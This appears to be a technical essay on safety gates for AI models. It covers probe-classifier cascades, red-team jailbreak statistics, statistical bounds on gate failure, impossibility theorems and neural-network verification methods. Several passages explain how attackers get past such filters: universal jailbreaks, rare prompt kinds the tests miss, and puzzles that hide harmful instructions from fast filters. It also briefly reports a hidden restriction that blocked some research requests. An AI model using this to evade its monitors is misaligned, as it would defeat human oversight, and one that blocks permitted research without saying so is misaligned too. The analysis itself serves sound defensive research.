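In the production system, the probe scores every exchange. If the score passes a threshold, a larger classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because an alarm only triggers the second check. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces such cascades back to a 2001 object detector by Viola and Jones, in which a first stage that needed little compute discarded most of the negative examples.

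Anthropic ran the system in shadow mode on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, so the gate made decisions without enforcing them. Of every 100,000 exchanges, it passed about 5,500 to the larger classifier and marked about 50 for refusal.

Paid attackers also spent an estimated 1,736 hours looking for a strategy that would get this system to answer eight target questions. In the table, an attack counts as a serious find if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

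| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious finds | Attempts | Finds per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

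The clearest gain is in compute use, which fell by a factor of about 40 between the second row and the last. The evidence for better security is weaker, because the last row is based on a single discovered vulnerability and the developers changed the questions and rewards partway through the series. Determined expert testers have also found ways past gates of this kind.

The probe and the larger classifier make less similar mistakes than two separate classifiers, and combining the probe with the larger classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone. This is compatible with Scrivens's Hölder bound because the bound limits the best possible classifier, and the improvement shows that neither classifier had reached that limit on its own.

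### Gates on the newest models

A gate can redirect a request instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that when a biology classifier fires on Claude Fable 5, the system sends the request to Opus 5, which has less biological capability. After a false alarm, the user gets a weaker answer instead of none. Anthropic accepts this drawback because it thinks misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

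How strict a gate needs to be depends on the model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) rates that model as no more capable overall than Fable 5. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, says its classifiers trigger 85% less often. He connects this with the model's smaller size and lack of cyber training, and doubts that the approach will work for long. Developers can also change what the classifiers block as their policy changes. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (2026), the cyber safeguards are meant to block the same risky exchanges as before but now let users look for vulnerabilities in source code.

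Users can report a false alarm only if they know a gate has acted. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo"* (2026) reports that Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a hidden restriction on some requests about language-model research. After complaints, the company withdrew the restriction within two days and said it would tell users when it blocks or redirects a request.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar cascade. A fast classifier checks whether a message concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a language model trained on the safety policy classifies the answer, and the system blocks high-risk answers. In some higher-risk uses, classifiers that read activations can also pause an answer while the system runs another check for harm. OpenAI trains these classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

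SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, the figures were 66.2% and 99%. These figures reflect the model's own refusals as well as the classifiers' blocks. In its test of Sol, SecureBio noted that the answers that got through varied in risk.

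The bell-curve formula from the first section gives a separation Δ of about 2.6 for Astra and 2.7 for Sol. On this test, Astra's safeguards look stricter than Sol's but no better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Both separations are far above the values Scrivens measured on simulated robots, which were all below 0.1. At Δ = 2.6, his ceiling for a million decisions with a total risk budget of 1 is about 15,700 acceptances. That is still under 2% of safe requests, so a usable chat service cannot keep to such a budget.

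### Why one missed request may be tolerable

Scrivens treats a single mistake as potentially disastrous. For biological weapons, OpenAI worries less about one answer that gets through, because an attacker would probably need tailored help over many steps.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model that treats a harmful project as a chain of steps. Based on their most successful attacker, they assume a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. For a ten-step project that needed a detailed answer at every step, the chance of getting them all would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Each added step lowers the attacker's chance of success, whereas repetition in Scrivens's setting works against the gate.

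The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker gets only one try at each. A universal jailbreak would break the first assumption, since a strategy that works at one step would probably work at the next. This is why the developers concentrate on universal jailbreaks. To limit retries, OpenAI reviews accounts that repeatedly trigger its monitors and can restrict or ban them.

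This argument doesn't apply to changes in a model's weights, where accepting one bad change affects every later answer. All of the developers' measurements above come from conversations, so they provide little evidence of how well a classifier could approve such changes.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose that a gate wrongly accepts an unsafe case with probability p, and that we run n independent tests. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

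(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. With 3,000 clean tests, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. The bound holds for any classifier, however large or complicated, because it depends only on the test results.

To show this way that a rate is below one in a million, we need about 3 million tests on unsafe cases without an error, each labeled by the oracle. Even for Scrivens's small robot, whose oracle takes 410 milliseconds per check, this would take about two weeks of computing. For a language model, people may have to label the difficult cases.

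We can also bound the failure rate when some tests fail. With one failure in n tests, the 95% upper limit is about 4.7/n. If we treat the 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's production system as independent tests, the limit is 0.024 serious finds per thousand attempts. This is higher than the 0.019 observed for the 2025 design, so the data don't rule out that the two systems are equally secure. The attempts were not actually independent, since attackers learn from each one.

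### Adversaries and new distributions

The 3/n bound applies only if the cases in use come from the same distribution as the test cases. Suppose the gate fails on every prompt of one unusual kind, which makes up 0.01% of the test distribution. A run of 3,000 random tests would miss this kind about three times in four. But an attacker who discovers it can send only prompts of that kind, and the gate will then fail every time, even though the bound was correct for the test distribution.

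An attacker can also keep trying. If each independent attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 63%. OpenAI accounts for this when it tests Astra against attackers that adapt over several turns. If an attacker gets n attempts, the model passes only if it withstands all of them.

Developers also test with attacks unlike those used in training. In one set of tests on Astra without its classifiers, half the attack prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts, with a 95% interval from 88.4% to 94.4%. The interval accounts for chance in which prompts were drawn, but not for attackers who work differently.

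OpenAI thinks any deep learning model likely has some universal jailbreaks, and it aims to make finding them take a lot of time and resources. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a response team that works on new findings around the clock, and repeat tests that check whether the system still stops every jailbreak found in earlier rounds. This ability to adapt is an advantage, but each repair changes the gate, so clean results from before the repair don't give a bound for the new version. The repaired cases also don't count as random tests, because the developers chose them to make the gate pass. OpenAI also warns that its safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity.

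A distribution can shift without an attacker, for example when people start using a model in a new language or for longer tasks. After launching Astra, OpenAI added a warning to the model's system card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The warning is about tests of the model's own behaviour, but the same reasoning applies to a gate.

### Conformal and sequential methods

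Conformal methods set the threshold so that the error rate has a guaranteed limit. Suppose we have 999 unsafe examples that the classifier did not see in training, and we want the gate to accept at most 1% of new unsafe cases. We rank the examples by their harm scores and set the threshold at the tenth-lowest score. The gate accepts a new case only if its score is below the threshold.

If the new case comes from the same source as the examples, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It is accepted only if it is among the ten lowest, which has a probability of at most 10/1,000, or 1%. This guarantee doesn't require the scores to follow a bell curve or the classifier to be good, though a poor classifier will reject more safe cases. But a limit of one in a million needs at least 999,999 unsafe examples. The 1% is also an average over possible sets of examples,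 so an unlucky set can give a threshold that accepts more than 1% of unsafe cases.

Some versions can handle a changing distribution. If we know how much more common each kind of case has become, we can weight the examples accordingly. If we don't know this, an adaptive version can tighten the threshold after each unsafe case the gate accepts and loosen it slightly after each one it rejects. Over a long run, the share of mistakes approaches the target even if an adversary chooses the cases. However, the threshold tightens only after a mistake, and many mistakes can still occur close together.

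The 3/n bound assumes that we chose n in advance. If we keep checking the results and stop when they look good, the error rate rises. A sequential test lets us stop at any time without raising the error rate. To test whether the failure rate is at least 0.1%, we start with a score of 1 and bet half the current score on each test passing, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly 0.1%. Each pass raises the score by 0.05%, and each failure roughly halves it. If the true rate is 0.1% or more, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so reaching 20 is good evidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

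With no failures, this takes about 6,000 tests, twice as many as the fixed bound needs, and each failure adds about 1,400. In return, developers can monitor a gate continuously and extend the test whenever they like. They still need correct labels for the cases the gate accepted. These labels are hard to get in deployment, because nobody reviews most accepted conversations and a successful attacker is unlikely to report the attack.

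## Whether the impossibility theorems favour proof over classification

Scrivens argues that no classifier gate can combine bounded risk with unbounded utility, but that the ball gate can. This is a weaker argument for proof than it seems, because the ball gate violates the assumption used to show that classifiers fail. Other authors have proved limits on verifiers, but most of these limits concern programs with unlimited memory or inputs and do not rule out proofs about a finite network.

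### The ball and absolute continuity

Theorem 1 assumes that any set of feature values with no unsafe changes also has no safe ones. This condition is called absolute continuity, written P⁺ ≪ P⁻. It is stronger than requiring some overlap between safe and unsafe changes, because it rules out any region, however small, that contains only safe changes, unless proposals have zero probability of landing there.

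If L is valid, all weights inside the ball are safe, and random proposals land there with positive probability. So P⁻(ball) = 0 and P⁺(ball) > 0, which means P⁺ is not absolutely continuous with respect to P⁻ in weight space. The likelihood ratio ℓ is then infinite inside the ball, which makes the constant C infinite, and the bound TPR ≤ C·δ^β no longer limits TPR.

Scrivens states the separation as Proposition 4, which makes two claims. The first, that a classifier with δ = 0 has TPR = 0, merely restates the definition of absolute continuity. The second, that a verifier can avoid this limit, relies on the ball, which violates absolute continuity. The claims are consistent only if the classifier uses features that don't show whether a proposal is in the ball, while the verifier uses the weights. But Scrivens also writes that his bound constrains "any binary decision rule" and that both gates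 receive proposals from the same two distributions. The ball gate is a binary decision rule because it either accepts or rejects, so on those terms its TPR would have to be zero.

In an example with a single weight θ, the checked centre is 0, proposals follow a standard normal distribution, and a proposal is unsafe if θ is 1 or more. About 16% of proposals are then unsafe.

Suppose a gate sees only the distance from the centre, |θ|. Distance doesn't separate safe and unsafe proposals perfectly, because the two are equally common at any distance of 1 or more. For example, 1.5 is unsafe and −1.5 is safe. But every proposal closer than 1 is safe, so a gate that accepts exactly those has δ = 0 and accepts 81% of the safe proposals.

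Now suppose the gate receives only the fractional part of θ, θ − ⌊θ⌋, so that 0.3, 1.3 and −0.7 all become 0.3. Each value it receives can come from a safe or an unsafe proposal, and absolute continuity holds. With δ = 1%, the best possible gate accepts only about 3% of the safe proposals. Only the information available to the gate has changed. Any rule that can use the distance can avoid the theorem's limit, whether it was derived from a proof or trained on examples.

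Neither of Scrivens's two arguments for the assumption closes this gap. He argues that nobody would need a gate if the distributions separated perfectly, but absolute continuity can also fail when they separate only partly, as in the example. In his list of exceptions, he treats an infinite divergence as equivalent to perfect separation, although one clean region is enough to make the divergence infinite.

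He also argues that every small neighbourhood of feature values contains both safe and unsafe changes. This is plausible for a short summary, such as the average of 240 weights, because whether a change is safe can depend on the details the summary leaves out. It is false for the weights themselves, because if the boundary between safe and unsafe is smooth, a safe point some distance from it has only safe points close by.

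Ten of the fifteen standard classifier configurations received all 240 raw weights, from which a gate could in principle compute the distance, so the theorem does not strictly cover them. This exception did not help them in practice, because with changes of the size they faced (σ = 0.01), the chi-squared formula for the ball gives a chance of about 10⁻²⁶⁸ that a proposal lands within 0.0073 of the centre. A gate that accepted only those proposals would still have "unbounded utility", because any fixed positive chance adds up to infinity over endless steps.

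### What labelled samples cannot establish

The best reply on Scrivens's behalf is that a classifier can meet both of Scrivens's conditions without its designer being able to know this from the examples. Suppose the designer of the gate that sees |θ| trains it on 100 unsafe examples and sets the threshold at half the distance of the closest one. The threshold will be about 0.5. The gate never accepts an unsafe proposal and accepts about 46% of the safe ones at every step, so it meets both conditions. But if weights between 0.3000 and 0.3001 were also unsafe, 1,000 random labelled proposals would miss that strip 96% of the time. The gate would then have a small, constant false acceptance rate, and its total risk would grow without limit.

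A margin and a Lipschitz constant can together rule out the strip. Suppose we can prove that the quantity that must stay positive equals 1 at the centre and changes by at most 2 per unit of weight. It is then at least 0.4 at θ = 0.3, so the network is safe there, as it is at every weight less than 0.5 from the centre. The constant limits how much the quantity can change between the sampled points, where there are no labels.

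This is an advantage of proof over learning, and it doesn't depend on Theorem 1. It requires a proof of L, though, which the robot's ball of radius 0.0073 lacks. Scrivens estimated that L from samples, so the ball is in effect a trained distance rule, and his safety factor of 2.5 plays the same role as the classifier designer's decision to halve the distance.

One of Scrivens's own experiments shows the risk. He added obstacles to the simulated arm's workspace and let the arm's controller improve through a series of balls, each around a newly checked centre. In one of five runs, the gate accepted 6 unsafe changes in 400 checks. A valid Lipschitz constant would have ruled these out on the checked scenarios.

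### How much rests on bell curves

The ceiling of 87 accepted changes in a million steps, and its slow growth, also depend on the assumption that the distributions are bell curves one standard deviation apart. The general form of Theorem 5 applies to other distributions too. The table shows the same calculation for other cases, with N = 1,000,000 and B = 1.

| Safe and unsafe changes | Best TPR at small δ | Ceiling |
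|---|---|---|
| Laplace curves (sharper peak, heavier tails), one standard deviation apart | 4.1·δ | 4.1 |
| Bell curves, one standard deviation apart | Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + 1) | 87 |
| Safe changes concentrated at one end of the feature | √δ | 1,000 |
| 10% of safe changes in a region with no unsafe ones | at least 0.1 | at least 100,000 |

The ceiling stops growing for the Laplace curves. In the last row, where absolute continuity fails, the ceiling grows in proportion to N, as a verifier's total does.

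In the √δ row, the feature is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 among unsafe changes, and the share of safe changes below any value x is √x. Absolute continuity holds because every region with safe changes also has unsafe ones. With the schedule δₙ = c/n², the best classifier has TPRₙ = √c/n. These terms have an infinite sum, so the classifier satisfies both conditions on a power-law schedule.

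The example shows that overlap alone is not enough for the impossibility. It doesn't refute Theorem 1, which also requires the divergence D_α to be finite for some α above p/(p − 1). Here p = 2, so α would have to exceed 2, but for this feature D_α is finite only when α is below 2. Scrivens states the finite-divergence condition in the theorem but omits it from his abstract, where he describes the result as covering any classifier gate under overlapping distributions.

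The same issue affects Theorem 3, the claim that nobody can improve the exponent in the bound. For bell curves with Δ = 1, Scrivens chooses α = 3, which gives β = 2/3, and argues that no valid bound can have a larger exponent. But D_α is finite at every α for bell curves, so he could always choose a larger α. Taking α = 10 gives β = 0.9 and C of about 90. At δ = 10⁻⁹, that bound is almost four times as tight as his. Scrivens's appendix shows that the best classifier's exponent tends to 1 as δ shrinks, which contradicts the conclusion he draws from it. The main theorem doesn't depend on his claim, which covers all pairs of distributions with a given divergence. The claim may still hold for them, but proving it would take an example like the one with √δ.

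### What the experiments compare

The fifteen standard classifiers kept the same threshold at every step, so their total error would grow without limit even if Theorem 1 were false. Testing the theorem would require tightening the threshold on a schedule and measuring how many safe changes the classifiers still accepted.

In a separate check, Scrivens set four trained classifiers to six false acceptance rates at three separations, and none of the 72 combinations exceeded the bound. However, a correctly proved inequality can only appear to fail through sampling error or a mistake in the code, so the check supports his calculations but doesn't show that real changes to a network's weights satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

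The size of the changes is a larger problem. The classifiers were tested on changes with σ = 0.01, while the ball's 500 acceptances came at σ = 0.00033. The ball's test contained no unsafe changes, so it can't measure δ, and a gate that accepted everything would also have scored 500 acceptances and no errors.

By the 3/n rule for clean test records, 500 safe proposals show with 95% confidence that at most about 0.6% of changes at this scale are unsafe. If L is valid, the true share is practically zero. With 240 independent weights, the length of a change varies so little around its typical value of 0.0051 that fewer than one proposal in a quadrillion would fall outside the ball. (An appendix gives an acceptance rate of about 50% at this scale, which fits neither the formula nor the 500 acceptances.)

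The high number of weights also makes the gate's acceptance rate fall sharply over a narrow range of σ. By the same formula, a ball of this radius accepts more than 99% of random changes at σ = 0.00042 and fewer than 1% at σ = 0.00055. At the classifiers' σ = 0.01, it effectively rejects all of them.

Scrivens's other tests give little evidence about whether the ball blocks harmful changes. The balls for the arm and the swimmer rejected 93 and 95 of 200 proposals, but he doesn't report how many of these were unsafe. On GPT-2, an older language model with 124 million weights, he counted a change as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 sampled changes inside the ball were safe, and so were 92 of 100 outside it.

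A fair comparison would give both gates the same proposals, at a scale where some are unsafe and the ball still accepts some. For random changes to the point robot, such a scale may not exist. With a proven L, developers can still use the ball to identify in advance which changes are too small to need the oracle, which an accept-everything gate cannot do. The experiments do not show that the ball makes better decisions than a classifier when the proposals include both safe and unsafe changes.

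### Undecidability and finite networks

The best-known limit on verifiers is Rice's theorem (1953), which concerns properties of what a program does rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

The proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops, which no algorithm can answer in every case. For any program M, we can build a new program that first runs M and then does something unsafe. The new program is unsafe if and only if M stops. A verifier that always gave the right answer would therefore solve the halting problem.

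The argument from Rice's theorem depends on programs that can run forever. A feed-forward network performs a fixed number of operations and then stops. If its inputs have a fixed number of bits, a computer could in principle check the property by running the network on every input. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, so this is infeasible in practice, but the property is still decidable. Rice's theorem becomes relevant again when a network runs in a loop with external memory and no limit on the number of steps.

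Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that the impossibility extends to finite systems. Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem shows that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. He infers from this that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations. He concedes that exhaustive search can certify any one fixed structure, which is all that a safety check for one network requires. He adds that even a single structure can require an impractical amount of computation in the worst case, though he notes that this doesn't make every specification hard.

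His result on self-modification is closer to Scrivens's setting. He represents each round of modification as a function Φ that turns one program into the next. For some choices of Φ, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the modified version has the same safety status as the original. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

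A gate has an easier task, because it only has to check the one version proposed. Since Φ is computable, the gate can obtain that version without running it, try to prove it safe, and reject it if the attempt fails. If versions can be arbitrary programs, a sound gate of this kind must reject some safe ones, as in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. In Scrivens's setting, each proposal is a list of weights for a network of fixed size, so the theorem about arbitrary programs doesn't apply.

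Input length matters for transformers. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study transformers that read a whole text and accept or reject it, and ask whether a given transformer accepts at least one text. A complete verifier has to answer this question to prove that a network never produces a forbidden output. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, ask a similar question about a class of fixed-precision transformers.

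| Setting | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Idealised arithmetic, texts of any length | Undecidable | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Precision that grows slowly with the text, any length | Undecidable | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Limited text length | Decidable, but NP-complete or harder | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Numbers with a fixed number of bits, any length | Decidable, but can take exponential time | Sälzer and colleagues |
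| Fixed precision, any length | Decidable, but can need exponential memory | Bergsträßer and colleagues |

Deployed models use numbers with a fixed number of bits and limit the length of their input, so their verification problems are decidable, but the computation required is still an obstacle. The impossibility theorems describe the worst case for verifiers that must always reach the right answer, and Sälzer and colleagues note that their undecidability result does not rule out incomplete methods. A Lipschitz certificate is incomplete, so computing one may be practical where complete verification is not. How much computation it takes and how tight it is are separate questions.

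Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses such results to argue that alignment cannot be guaranteed in general for open-ended use. He accepts that worst-case hardness does not make every restricted system or property hard to verify. He also cites a 2026 proof by Ayushi Agarwal that a finite number of observations cannot, in general, certify a property over an unlimited range of inputs. That limit counts at least as much against a classifier gate, because the evidence that the gate works is its record on a finite set of tests.

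### The argument from Kolmogorov complexity

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) claims a limit on AI safety verification that remains even with unlimited computing power. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million random bits almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can output them.

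Hasan encodes an AI system's input, its output and a safety policy as one string x, and writes P(x) for the statement that the output complies with the policy. He assumes that compliant strings are common enough that some have very high complexity K(x). His theorem states that a sound formal system cannot prove "P(x) and K(x) > n" for any x once n is large enough.

The proof adapts a 1974 result by Gregory Chaitin. Suppose the system could prove such a statement. A short program could then search through the system's proofs until it found a proof of one, and print the x in that statement. This program needs a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes about log n bits. For large n, the program's total length is below n, so K(x) is also below n, which contradicts the statement the system proved.

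Hasan concludes from this that no verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity. That doesn't follow, because a verifier only has to prove P(x), not K(x) > n, which is the unprovable part of the statement.

A simple policy gives a counterexample. Let a string comply if its first bit is 0. Half of all strings of any length then comply, which is more than enough for Hasan's assumption. These include strings of arbitrarily high complexity, yet a verifier can certify each one by reading a single bit. More generally, if a calculation that always finishes can check the policy, a record of that calculation is a proof. Hasan's own examples, such as a minimum stopping distance, are usually of this type. Some policies are undecidable, and any verifier for them must be incomplete, but this is due to the policy rather than the complexity of the case.

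His remedy is to attach a proof to each output, so that a checker can verify one case at a time. But he defines verification as the existence of a proof in the formal system, so if a true case had no proof in that system, nobody could attach one. The theorem therefore doesn't weaken the case for verifiers or support his alternative. It also doesn't apply to a certificate for a finite network, because such a certificate covers a whole region of inputs or weights and doesn't involve K(x).

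### Hardness results for filters

Cryptography provides a different kind of limit, which applies directly to checks on prompts and outputs. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some language models, no efficient prompt filter exists. Their construction hides a harmful instruction in a puzzle that takes a known amount of computation to solve, inside a prompt that looks ordinary. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, but a filter that runs much faster than the model does not, so it can't tell the harmful prompt from an innocent one.

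The result assumes that such puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. It also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's weights and internal computations when in use. In two further versions, the model shares a secret key with the attacker or has a public key that the attacker can use. In both, the attacker can defeat even filters that are allowed more time than the model, as long as that time doesn't grow exponentially.

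The theorem shows that such models can exist, and Ball and colleagues accept that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way. They reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. One example is a flaw in Ethereum contracts that many considered a theoretical curiosity until an attacker used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million.

The theorem applies equally to classifiers and proof-based filters that see only the prompt. It does not apply to a Lipschitz certificate computed from the weights, or to a probe that reads the model's activations, such as the one in Anthropic's 2026 cascade. The theorem therefore counts against filters that work from outside the model and gives a reason to use information from inside it, whether to train a classifier or to construct a proof.

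The impossibility result on output filters puts trained classifiers and proof-based checks in the same position. For any language model, one can construct a second whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's answers, even if the filter runs longer than the model. The construction depends on an oracle for harm that neither the model nor the filter can consult. In that setting, there would be no one to label a classifier's training examples and no statement of the property for a verifier to prove.

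## How tightly verifiers can bound an ordinary network

A Lipschitz certificate is only as useful as the constant behind it. For a network that nobody designed with certification in mind, the constants we can compute quickly are usually far too large. Other verifiers get tighter bounds by doing more work. A network with two hidden units is enough to show the difference:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

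If x is positive, the first unit outputs x and the second outputs 0. If x is negative, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs −x. For x between −1 and 1, the output never exceeds 1, and it never changes by more than the input does. The true maximum and the true Lipschitz constant are therefore both 1.

### Multiplying the constants of the layers

The quickest way to bound L is to take one layer at a time. If one layer stretches distances by at most 3 and the next by at most 2, the two together stretch them by at most 6. For a weight matrix W, the largest possible stretch is its spectral norm ‖W‖, which is the greatest length that Wv can have when v has length 1. ReLU never increases a distance, so it counts as 1. Biases shift both points equally and drop out. For a network with k weight matrices,

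L ≤ ‖W_k‖ · … · ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖

In the example, the first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), whose length is √2 times that of x, so the layer's norm is √2. The second layer adds the two hidden values. It maps the vector (1, 1), which has length √2, to 2, so its norm is also √2. The product of the two norms is 2, twice the true constant.

The bound is too high because the two layers can't both stretch the same change by their maximum factor. The second layer reaches its maximum only if both hidden units change by the same amount in the same direction. But whenever x changes, either one unit stays at 0 or one rises while the other falls.

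The error multiplies with depth. Taking the absolute value ten times in a row still gives |x|, so the true constant of ten such blocks is 1, but the product of the norms is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. In the image example from the first section, a margin of 2.0 gives a certified radius of 1.41 with L = 1, but only 0.0014 with L = 1,024. Brau and colleagues describe this estimate as easy to compute but overly pessimistic.

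Programs often compute spectral norms by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose. The result approaches the norm from below, so stopping early gives a value slightly too small to be the upper bound that a proof needs.

Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, even for two-layer ReLU networks. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) gives this hardness as its reason for using the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants instead, and it constrains the layers during training to keep that product small.

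### Semidefinite bounds and sampled estimates

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2019, finds a tighter constant by using a fact that the product ignores. When the input of a ReLU changes by d, its output changes by some amount between 0 and d. Suppose that x changes by d, the first hidden unit by a and the second by b. The second unit's input changes by −d, so

a² ≤ a·d and b² ≤ −b·d

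Adding these gives a² + b² ≤ (a − b)·d. The output changes by a + b, and

(a + b)² = 2(a² + b²) − (a − b)² ≤ 2(a − b)·d − (a − b)² = d² − (a − b − d)² ≤ d²

The output therefore never changes by more than the input, which proves that L = 1. LipSDP automates this kind of argument. It gives each unit's inequality a weight of zero or more and searches for the weights that prove the smallest L. The search is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem that constrains a matrix's eigenvalues. Applying LipSDP to each of the ten blocks separately gives L = 1 for the whole chain.

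The matrix has a row and a column for every hidden unit, so 100,000 units would mean ten billion entries. Most of these are zero, which solvers can exploit, but the method is still practical mainly for small networks.

The CLEVER score, from 2018, avoids this computation by estimating L from samples. It measures how steeply the margin changes at many batches of random points near the input, keeps the steepest value from each batch and fits an extreme-value distribution to those values. The upper limit of the fitted distribution is the estimate of L, and the score is the margin divided by that estimate.

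Like Scrivens's sampled constant for the robot, this estimate is no proof, because the samples can miss the steepest part. Two ReLU units are enough to produce a step of height 1 that is a millionth wide:

1,000,000·ReLU(x) − 1,000,000·ReLU(x − 0.000001)

Ten thousand random points between −1 and 1 have a 99.5% chance of all missing this step. The function would then look completely flat, although its Lipschitz constant is a million.

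A counterexample puts an upper limit on the radius a verifier can certify. If an attack changes the label at a distance of 0.5, no valid certificate for that input can have a radius above 0.5. The gap between this distance and the certified radius is the most a tighter proof could add.

### Intervals and linear bounds

A global Lipschitz constant has to hold for all inputs, including those far from the one we care about. Bound propagation instead computes limits on each unit's value over only the region around that input.

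The simplest version uses intervals. If x lies between −1 and 1, so does −x. After ReLU, both hidden units lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice. But the bound of 2 is too high because, as in the first section's example, each unit is bounded separately even though both depend on the same x.

After ten blocks, intervals still give a bound of 2. The first block's output can't be negative, so in every later block the first unit passes the value on unchanged and the second outputs 0. The product of norms can't account for this, so it reaches 1,024.

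CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps track of the dependence on x by using linear relaxation. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. Suppose that a unit's input z lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Such a unit is unstable, because its ReLU may or may not set the value to zero. The line from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u) is never below the ReLU, so

ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

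With l = −1 and u = 1, the right-hand side is (z + 1)/2. The first unit has z = x and the second has z = −x, which gives

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The terms in x cancel, and the bound equals the true maximum. Interval arithmetic loses this cancellation because it replaces each unit with numbers immediately, while CROWN keeps formulas until the end. In a deeper network, CROWN starts from the output and substitutes these lines layer by layer until the formula contains only the input.

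The lower line can be α·z for any α between 0 and 1, and the choice of α matters. Take the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which simply returns x. Its upper bound needs an upper line for the first unit and a lower line for the second:

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 + α·x

At x = 1, the right-hand side is 1 + α, so the bound is 2 when α = 1 and exactly 1 when α = 0. An extension called α-CROWN optimizes these slopes by gradient steps, much as training optimizes weights.

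| Method | Bound on the maximum, one block | Bound on the maximum, ten blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | 2 | 1,024 |
| LipSDP, block by block | 1 | 1 |
| Intervals | 2 | 2 |
| Linear relaxation (CROWN) | 1 | 1 |
| True value | 1 | 1 |

(A Lipschitz constant limits the maximum here because the output at x = 0 is 0 and x moves at most 1 from there.)

### Splitting the problem until the bound is exact

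Linear relaxation is not always exact. A network shaped like a tent shows this:

t(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)

On the interval from −1 to 1, t(x) stays at 0 until x = 0, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and returns to 0 at x = 1. Suppose we want to prove that it stays below 0.6. The relaxation gives

t(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2α·(x − 0.5)

The best choice is α = 1/4, which cancels the terms in x and leaves a bound of 0.75. The property is true, but this bound doesn't prove it.

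We can now split the first unit into its two cases. If x is 0 or less, both units output 0, so t(x) = 0. If x is 0 or more, the first unit equals x exactly and needs no upper line. The bound becomes x − 2α·(x − 0.5), and setting α = 1/2 reduces it to 0.5. So t(x) stays below 0.6 in both cases, which proves the property.

This procedure is branch and bound. The verifier bounds a case, drops it if the bound proves the property there, and otherwise splits on another unstable unit. It stops early if it finds a counterexample. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network is linear within that case, so linear programming can settle the case exactly, which makes the method complete. But 30 unstable units have about a billion combinations, so the method's speed depends on how many of them good bounds can rule out early.

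Reluplex (2017) was an early complete verifier. It extends the simplex method for linear programming by treating the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables. It first finds values that satisfy the linear constraints, then repairs input-output pairs that break the ReLU rule. It splits a ReLU into two cases only when repairs keep failing.

Mixed-integer programming hands the choice of cases to a general solver. It describes each unstable unit y = ReLU(z) with a switch s that is either 0 or 1:

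y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·s, y ≤ z − l·(1 − s)

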